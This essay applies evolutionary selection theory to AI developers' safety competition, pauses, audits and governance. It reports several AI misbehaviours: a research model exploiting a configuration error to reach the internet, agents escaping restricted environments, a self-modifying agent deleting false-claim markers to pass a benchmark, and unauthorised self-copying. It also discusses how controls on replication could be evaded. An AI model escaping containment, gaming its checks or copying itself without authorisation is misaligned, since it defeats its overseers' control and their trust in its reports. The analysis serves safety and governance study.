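
None of these commitments covers a close race against less careful competitors, the situation with the highest risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause in such a race.

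Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave three further reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, a RAND report had called the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

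According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave competition as a reason for the change, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics saw the change as a broken promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

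This is good evidence that Anthropic expected caution to become a disadvantage, but weak evidence that it already was one. No cautious developer had lost its place to a careless one. Anthropic said it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, and its revenue grew fast while the old pledge was in force. In the Price equation, the change counts as redesign in anticipation of selection.

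The old policy may also have made other developers more cautious for a time. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. If developers copy each other's safety policies, they may also loosen their own when a competitor does.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed training, though no law required it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training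 on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

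These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition forces every developer to go as fast as it can. The strength of that evidence depends on why the companies slowed down.

**Conscience** is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's delay than for OpenAI's. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI stopped after a model escaped. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that he has worried about them since at least 2016. Sincere concern doesn't exclude other motives, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

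Liability is a better explanation in OpenAI's case. Since an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another escape could bring lawsuits as well as embarrassment, so losing 11 days of training may have been better for the company than continuing.

Customers could matter to both companies because businesses give AI agents access to their files and software. But neither company has shown that it gained or kept customers by pausing.

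Fear of regulation is a plausible motive for OpenAI, which might hope to avoid stricter rules by acting first. Anthropic's position is different because Amodei used the same essay to call for mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. A law that slowed every developer would remove the disadvantage of slowing alone.

The companies also had self-interested reasons to do this work. Anthropic used part of its delay to protect its model weights and research secrets from theft, and Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Better security helps the developer as well as the public. A decision not to build a dangerous capability at all would be a stronger test of whether a developer will accept a loss to benefit others.

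Investors didn't immediately punish Anthropic for the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the shares rose 8% after the announcement, a gain of roughly $100 billion at a valuation of around $1.3 trillion. Other news may also have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of whether Anthropic will lose customers next year because of the delay.

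If conscience alone explains the pauses, developers that pause should gradually fall behind those that don't, but they may not if lawsuits, customers or regulators make carelessness expensive. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can't show which explanation is right, since both slowed down within about ten weeks of each other.

### When buyers want what everyone wants

Selection among developers can also favour safety, because some failures hurt the buyer first. A company whose AI agent deletes its files or exceeds its permissions has good reason to switch suppliers. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy rose when mistakes cost money, even though nobody told the agents to be accurate.

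Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million and prevents $100 million of damage. If customers would suffer at least $20 million of that damage, and know that the safeguard works, they will pay enough extra to cover its cost. Selection among developers then favours the safeguard. If nearly all the damage falls on other people, developers without the safeguard do better, unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm.

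Conflict is therefore most likely over harms that buyers don't suffer or can't detect. A fraudster may even prefer a model that helps with fraud, so the developer can profit from a model that harms the public. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also mainly protect people who aren't its customers. But such a safeguard can survive without a reward if it costs the developer little, because selection against it is then weak.

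## Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that AI is entering one

Some conflicts between levels of selection have ended because the lower-level units lost most of their chances to compete. An animal's cells descend from cells that once lived alone, but a skin cell today leaves no descendants outside its body, however fast it divides. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition when formerly independent units become parts of a larger unit that is selected as a whole. Several researchers now argue that AI could be involved in another such transition, though they disagree about which units would join to form the larger one.

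### How independent units became parts

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in 1995. One of their criteria, quoted in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), is that units which could replicate on their own before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of something larger. Three of the standard examples are:

- **Chromosomes.** Genes that had copied themselves separately became linked. A gene on a chromosome is normally copied once, along with all its neighbours, so it can't outpace them.
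- **The eukaryotic cell.** A bacterium came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants and can't live outside them.
- **Multicellular bodies.** Cells that stayed together after dividing came to depend on each other, and most of them gave up producing offspring.

Leo Buss argued in 1987 that animal bodies could evolve only once something stopped their cell lineages from competing to become eggs and sperm. Richard Michod described the change as a transfer of fitness, in which cells stop reproducing independently and the body begins to reproduce as a whole. Samir Okasha linked it to a shift between the two ways of counting a group's success, from how much its members multiply to how many new groups it produces.

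Critics complained that the original list of eight transitions mixed different kinds of event. Some created a larger individual, while others, such as the origin of language, mainly changed how information is stored and passed on. The biologist Paul Rainey separates the two in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). A population of self-copying programs that displaced humans would be a new kind of evolving thing, but it would be a transition in the first sense only if formerly separate units had become parts of a whole.

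### Mechanisms that keep parts from competing

Selection within a group depends on how much its members differ and how much a member gains by competing. A mechanism can therefore suppress this selection by removing the differences or the gain. It can also punish members who compete, so that they do worse than those who hold back.

| Mechanism | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Development from a single cell | All the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and start out nearly identical | Removes variation |
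| Separate germ line | Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in life | Removes the reward |
| Fair meiosis | Each of a parent's two copies of a chromosome has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm | Removes the reward |
| Organelles from one parent | Offspring usually get their mitochondria only from the mother, so unrelated mitochondria don't meet in one cell | Removes variation |
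| Worker policing in honeybees | Workers eat eggs that other workers lay, and attack the layers | Removes the reward and punishes |

Fair meiosis gives each of an organism's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, credits Egbert Leigh with the insight that a gene can then leave more copies only by helping the whole organism have more offspring. Lewontin's mouse gene variants are an exception because they get into more than their fair share of the sperm.

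Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Whether other workers gain by destroying these eggs, known as policing, depends on how many males the queen has mated with. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4k), where k is the number of males, assuming each fathers an equal share of the workers. This is 0.375 with one male, so she does better if her sisters' sons survive, but it falls to 0.15 with ten, so she does better if the queen's sons replace them. But workers that police are less likely to lay eggs themselves, as *The hidden cost of altruistic policing* notes.

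### Frank's model of mutual policing

Relatives have some reason to restrain themselves, but many cooperative groups consist of members that are barely related. In 1995, Steven Frank showed how policing could evolve in such groups. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains the model more fully. It starts without policing:

w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

Here z is an individual's competitiveness and Z is its group's average. The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources, which grows with its competitiveness. The second is what the group produces, which falls as its members compete harder, for example when herders overgraze a shared pasture.

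Let r be relatedness, the same quantity as F in the threshold for a costly trait. When everyone has competitiveness Z, a small increase in an individual's own competitiveness changes its fitness by (1 − r)/Z − 1 times that increase. Gain and loss balance at Z = 1 − r, where every individual has a fitness of r. Without policing, a group therefore does well if its members are close relatives but wastes most of what it could produce if they are strangers.

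Now let individuals spend effort a on policing, at a cost c per unit, and let A be the group's average effort:

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Members now share a fraction A of the resources equally and compete only for the rest. Policing also reduces the damage that competition does to the group, from Z to (1 − A)Z.

Suppose nobody polices and a rare mutant appears that invests a small amount δ. Its group's average is rδ, because the mutant's relatives tend to share the trait. The mutant's fitness is

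w = r(1 − cδ)[1 + δ(1 − r)]

For small δ, this exceeds the usual fitness of r if

r < 1 − c

So policing spreads more easily when relatedness is low. If c = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the mutant's fitness is 4.8% above everyone else's in groups of five unrelated members, where r is 0.2, but 1.1% below when r is 0.8. When relatedness is low, competition has destroyed so much that even a little policing gives a net benefit, while close relatives already restrain themselves and have less to gain.

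Once policing starts to spread in this model, selection pushes it towards complete control, but individuals also invest more in competing because part of that effort now goes into evading the police. If competing itself uses up resources, policing and competitiveness often settle at intermediate levels. Small differences in resources can produce large differences in how much individuals police. In one of Frank's examples, individuals with 7.5% more resources than average police twice as much as average, and those with 7.5% less don't police at all.

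*The evolution of competition and policing* cites studies of vespid wasps that fit the main prediction, with policing most common where relatedness was lowest. But *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (2010) gives reasons to expect less policing than Frank's model predicts. His model assumes that policing can recover everything a group loses to selfishness, and without that assumption full policing doesn't evolve. Policing is also harder to evolve in large groups, and easier to maintain than to start.

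### Cancer as a failure of suppression

A body starts from one cell, but its cells mutate as they divide, so they become genetically different. A separate germ line keeps mutant body cells from passing their genes to offspring, but it doesn't stop tumour cells from outgrowing their neighbours while the body lives.

Bodies have other defences. Damaged cells often kill themselves, and immune cells destroy many abnormal ones. But any defence that misses some cells also selects for the cells it misses, which is one reason tumours become resistant to drugs.

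A few cancers have even outlived the animals they arose in. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours that pass between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. Their cells have become separate lineages that mutate and undergo selection across many hosts. The paper also describes the opposite outcome in bacteria, where mutants that exploit a simple group can, under suitable conditions, act as the seeds of new groups, somewhat like a germ line. A cheating part can therefore become either an independent parasite or a component of a new individual.

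### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of a new major evolutionary transition in *Evolvable AI*. Szathmáry helped to create the theory of such transitions. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In their ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become more common.

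Both scenarios have precedents in software. Engineers have used genetic algorithms to breed solutions to difficult problems since the 1960s. Tierra, an example of the ecosystem scenario, was an experiment in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time inside a closed system. Parasites evolved there without any human selecting them.

Müller and his colleagues think breeding could turn into the ecosystem scenario. They argue that animal breeders selected traits such as milk yield that didn't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. A system could also do harm without human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of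 mammals without any intelligence.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for programs that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each copy of a program makes 20 new copies and then stops copying. A removal tool deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the copies of a rare variant. Each ordinary copy therefore leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, and each variant copy leaves 2, so the ordinary program dies out while the variant doubles every round.

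The researchers conclude that human control over reproduction has to be complete. That is a sensible margin of safety, but the argument doesn't quite require it. Each copy of a variant has to leave fewer than one surviving new copy on average, even if the variant is the hardest to remove. If each copy made only five new ones, for example, the variant would leave 0.5 survivors per copy and die out too. Keeping every variant below this threshold is difficult because a large population keeps producing new ones, and nobody can test the removal tool on all of them beforehand.

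### Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI selfish. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But they think evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it, and that AI today resembles a domesticated species. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so those systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger could be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

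On this view, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since many choose their own mates. It also notes that dog breeders select strongly against attacks on people. This weakens the contrast Müller and his colleagues draw, because breeders have often selected for controllability itself.

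In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as evidence that AI can be both capable and controllable. Engineers have selected them for strength for decades, and they are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that can write code and use the internet has far more ways to get around a restriction, so chess programs are weak evidence that such agents can be controlled.

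The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and his colleagues think that open weights make AI look more like an ecology, since anyone can copy and modify a model, and some users will favour models that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and this was still domestication. He adds that breeders with so many different aims are less likely to produce one common type, such as a selfish and domineering AI.

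Boudry is right that having many human selectors isn't the same as having none. His point about variety is weaker, because selectors with different aims can share a preference. If users everywhere favour agents that persist until a task is done, and such agents also tend to ignore restrictions, many separate choices could make models more likely to ignore restrictions.

Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. Both descriptions are partly right. People set the criterion, but they didn't foresee that an agent would satisfy it by deleting the markers for false claims, as one reportedly did.

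### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS, which had published *Evolvable AI*, later printed a letter from Boudry, condensed from his essay, and a reply. In the letter, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the estimate of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that possible harm on this scale justifies precautions before anyone is certain. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that precautions can also do harm by delaying useful technology, although he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

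The reply argues that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. Boudry is right that dog breeders also worked without understanding genes, but a dangerous dog is one animal, while every copy of a model has the same fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the model is then used a million times a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

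Boudry argues that a language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread because the pattern fools predators. According to Boudry, deployed models have no such feedback loop, and developers retrain models that deceive. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits his account. But a loop exists whenever a candidate system's answers influence which candidate its developer builds on. If undetected deception improves a system's test results, its traits can spread through its successors, as they do in Harris's model, even if the system has no intentions. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter.

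The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others where they spread by exploiting weaknesses in computers. These experiments are better evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and spread than that they are evolving, and Müller and his colleagues acknowledge that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep reproducing despite attempts to remove them.

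Even then, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, so they are a poor guide to programs that might need only the same electricity and computers.

### Rainey's conditions for a human-AI individual

In a 2025 PNAS paper, Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked instead whether humans and AI could together become one evolutionary individual, and compared this with the origin of the eukaryotic cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes one possible future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg saw early signs in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's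 growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

Rainey (2026) says that dependence on AI would become an evolutionary transition only if combinations of humans and AI differed, reproduced as combinations, passed on their differences and succeeded at different rates. People's dependence on electricity doesn't meet these conditions, because households don't inherit different kinds of electricity that make some families larger than others. Rainey considers three ways humans and AI could meet them.

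| Route | What would have to happen | Would a new individual form? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI that doesn't reproduce | AI systems last for generations and change which people or groups do well | Not without reproduction of the combination |
| AI lineages that reproduce | Humans pair with evolving AI systems, and their reproductive interests become aligned | Possibly, as with the eukaryotic cell |
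| AI inherited within families | Each child receives an AI system derived from its parents' systems | Possibly, and Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate |

Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the first route. The second would need policing or a choice of partners, because independent AI lineages could have interests that conflict with people's. The third would need a rule of transmission, such as a law or custom under which children's systems start from their parents' data and settings. Families already pass on devices and accounts, but only loosely.

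Rainey's account doesn't resolve a timing problem with the third route. A human generation lasts about 25 years. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks, and at that rate there would be about 118 replacements in a generation. The child's system would resemble the parents' only if something other than the model, such as a personal memory, survived them all. The route also requires families to differ in their AI, and they differ little if most of them use the same few models.

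Businesses could change faster. Rainey observes that they vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system and recruit new people around it, creating a daughter company that resembled the first. Competition could then favour the companies that produced the most daughters, and those companies might keep only workers who followed the system's routines. This kind of selection, in which success is measured by the number of groups instead of the number of members, is rare among today's AI developers.

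Rainey warns that humans might not end up in charge of such a combination. In the ancient partnership, the archaeon's side gave rise to the cell nucleus, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Having built AI would not protect humans, because selection on the combination as a whole favours whichever arrangement reproduces best. But the comparison applies only once the combination reproduces, and nobody has shown that any human-AI combination does.

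### Who decides which systems are copied

Boudry and *Evolvable AI* agree that uncontrolled reproduction is dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Evidence about who decides which systems are copied, and on what grounds, could narrow that disagreement.

| Who decides | Grounds for copying | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's staff | Test results, cost and expected demand | A breeder |
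| Many users of open weights | Each user's own purpose, including harmful ones | Many breeders |
| An automated program that people set up | A score that people defined | A breeder using a fixed rule |
| Nobody, because copies spread by themselves | Whatever escapes removal and finds computing power | An ecosystem |

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest checking five properties of an AI system: whether it can create new copies, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and whether it has access to outside tools and computers. They also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and modified weights, which would show whether a system could form a lineage. These records would distinguish breeding from an ecosystem only if they also showed who authorised each copy, because a closely supervised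 experiment could have all five properties.

Why a model was copied is harder to establish than who decided to copy it. A release team may choose a model because it is honest or because the team failed to notice that it isn't, and both decisions would look like breeding in the records. To tell them apart, researchers could show one group of evaluators the usual test results and another group the same results plus a full account of what each candidate had done. If the second group often chose different candidates, the first group's choices probably depended partly on what the candidates had concealed.

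Boudry's comparison with domestication would be much weaker if that happened regularly, or if unauthorised copies kept producing modified copies despite efforts to remove them. The warning about breeding would look weaker if models became much more capable over several generations while staying as easy to inspect and shut down as their predecessors.

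## Governance that suppresses harmful competition between developers

Bodies and bee colonies evolved ways to keep their parts from competing, and governments and AI developers can design similar ones. The table sorts possible measures by the part of the selection process they change and gives one existing example of each.

| Measure | What it changes | Existing example | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
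|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | How much developers differ in safety | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | European Commission | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 |
| Liability | What a developer loses when its product does harm | EU Product Liability Directive | Courts, when injured people sue | Compensation | National laws due by 9 December |
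| Audits | Whether cheating pays | Illinois's SB 315 | Private auditors and the state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Law starts in January 2027, audits in January 2028 |
| Limits on replication or computing power | Which models developers can build or copy | American export controls on chips | US Commerce Department | Fines and prison | In force since October 2022 |
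| Shared gains | What a developer loses when a rival wins | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI itself | None | Promise made in 2018 |

### Standards, liability, gates and shared gains

A common standard reduces the variation that selection acts on. Suppose three developers use 2%, 6% and 10% of their computing power for safety tests, and each percentage point slows their growth by the same amount. If a law sets a minimum of 6%, the average share rises at once from 6% to 7.3%. The variance falls by two-thirds, so selection against safety testing weakens by two-thirds too, and no developer can legally go below 6%.

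The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a minimum. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

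American states have chosen a looser approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same template as earlier laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws standardise what developers publish more than how safe their models are. Each large developer must follow a safety framework that it writes itself, which may encourage modest promises because they are easier to keep. Under the Senate's version of the act, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its policy change of February 2026 under that rule.

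State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against what the White House called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress or the courts could override one.

Liability lets developers act differently from one another but makes it more expensive for them to cause harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. By contrast, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

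Liability works badly for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the developer responsible has $100 billion in assets. A safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point is worth $10 billion to society but saves the developer only $1 billion in expected payments. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

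Limits on replication apply before any harm occurs. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication" and to treat variants of a model as genetic material. Read strictly, this would mean that an AI system could make copies only with permission, and that its developer would record and contain new variants much as a laboratory does with engineered microbes. An unapproved variant would leave no descendants, however well it performed. But such limits cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. The Senate's version of SB 315 sets a much weaker limit, under which a large developer may not build or deploy a frontier model in Illinois from January 2027 unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

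Developers have less reason to race when they share in each other's gains. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's victory less. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and its investors could lose most of the value of their investment if it keeps the promise. A contract that gave each developer a share of the others' profits would be easier to enforce, but it would also weaken their reasons to compete on price.

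### Auditors and who chooses them

Like policing among honeybees, an audit is meant to remove the gain from cheating. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures, while Illinois adds independent verification. In the Senate's version, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

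The audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, which is easier to determine than whether a model is safe. It also happens only once a year, so if a developer replaced its leading model every eleven weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, one audit would cover four or five models, some of them already out of use.

The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $1 billion based on Anthropic's first nine months of the year alone. A developer could still lose customers over a damaging audit report, which may matter more than the fine.

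Developers also choose and pay their auditors. The Illinois bill forbids developers and auditors to hold financial interests in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But a developer can still hire whichever auditor it expects to be lenient. Lenient auditors would then win more clients, and this selection among auditors would undermine a rule meant to restrain developers. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could copy that arrangement without changing what auditors examine.

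#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
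2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so "audited" could mean something different at each company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

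On 3 December, the signatories agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. A company that misses a deadline risks only embarrassment unless the government turns the accord into law.

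Developers are also not required to give the government access to unreleased models. A June 2026 executive order encourages them to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

#### Embedded evaluators

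In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. No law requires it, and no penalty applies if either company withdraws.

Embedded evaluators who watched release decisions as they happened could learn things a yearly audit would miss, such as how the candidates a developer rejected differed from those it released or trained further. Outsiders need these data to measure selection inside a developer, and currently lack them. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's outlook, and they depend on the company for access. They would be more independent if someone other than the company appointed them and they could publish without its consent.

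### Graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma

Harré uses a game to show how large a penalty has to be. Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Whatever the other prisoner does, defecting saves a year, so both defect and serve two years when they could have served one.

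Harré then adds a penalty that grows with repeated offences. A player who has defected k times serves an extra λk years for defecting, where λ sets how severe the penalty is. The table gives one player's time in jail.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 + λk | 2 + λk |

Defecting saves the player one year but adds a penalty of λk years, so once λk > 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If λ is 0.4 and k counts the current defection, the added penalty is 0.4 years for the first defection, 0.8 for the second and 1.2 for the third. The player therefore gains from the first two defections and stops before the third.

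Harré expects players who look ahead, including AI systems, to avoid even the lightly punished early offences, but that doesn't follow from this game alone. Two defections save a player two years and add 1.2 years of punishment, so a player who plans ahead still chooses exactly two, unless the other player retaliates. Light penalties for first offences make sense for farmers who take too much water, since an honest mistake does little damage, but they are dangerous if a developer's first offence could cause a disaster.

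The penalty needed to deter defection is larger when detection is imperfect. If inspectors catch a quarter of defections, the penalty must exceed four years for the expected penalty to exceed one year. Illinois's fines are also graduated, from $1 million to $3 million, but they would not outweigh a $50 million gain from breaking the rule even if the state caught every violation.

Players can also punish each other directly, without a central enforcer. Under tit-for-tat, each player copies what the other did last time. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' safeguards is somewhat similar. Tit-for-tat works better with two players than with many, because a developer that drops its safeguards to punish one careless rival also endangers everyone else.

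#### Ostrom's design principles

Graduated sanctions are one of eight principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that successfully share forests, pastures, fisheries or groundwater. Wilson, who worked with her to extend the principles to other kinds of groups, thinks the principles work by suppressing self-serving behaviour within a group, so that members succeed mainly when the group does. The table compares the eight principles with current AI governance.

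| Ostrom's principle | Nearest counterpart for AI developers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | SB 315's audits cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Smaller developers |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Each developer writes its own safety framework | A minimum level of safety |
| A say for those affected | Companies in the accord meet to set standards | The public |
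| Accountable monitors | External auditors | Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose |
| Graduated sanctions | Illinois's rising fines | Fines large enough to deter |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | A planned channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents | Anyone with authority to settle a dispute |
| Freedom to self-govern | The White House accord | A fallback if self-government fails |
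| Nested layers of governance | Companies, states, federal government and EU | A global layer with any power |

The communities Ostrom studied had advantages that AI developers lack. Villagers who share a pasture can count each other's cows, and most of them expect to need the pasture for decades. A developer can hide a training run from its rivals, and it may believe that the race will be over in a few years.

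### Only one world

The hardest objection to global governance, which comes from evolutionary theory, is that selection can't produce global restraint. Bees that police each other and chromosomes that divide fairly became common because the colonies and organisms that had them left more descendants than those without them. But there is only one human world, and if it fails to restrain dangerous AI, no better-governed world will replace it.

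Wilson replies that people can do deliberately what selection does blindly, by making the welfare of the whole planet their goal, trying different practices and copying the ones that work. He points out that cultural change often works this way at smaller scales, without groups having to compete. In terms of the Price equation, global restraint would come from redesign instead of selection.

History partly supports this reply. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without another planet's experience to learn from. It helped that a few large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret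 weapons programme. Foresight was enough to write both treaties, but they differed in how easily countries could check compliance and how much anyone gained by cheating.

Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors could find most of the data centres involved. But they can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need access to code and data that companies and armies keep secret.

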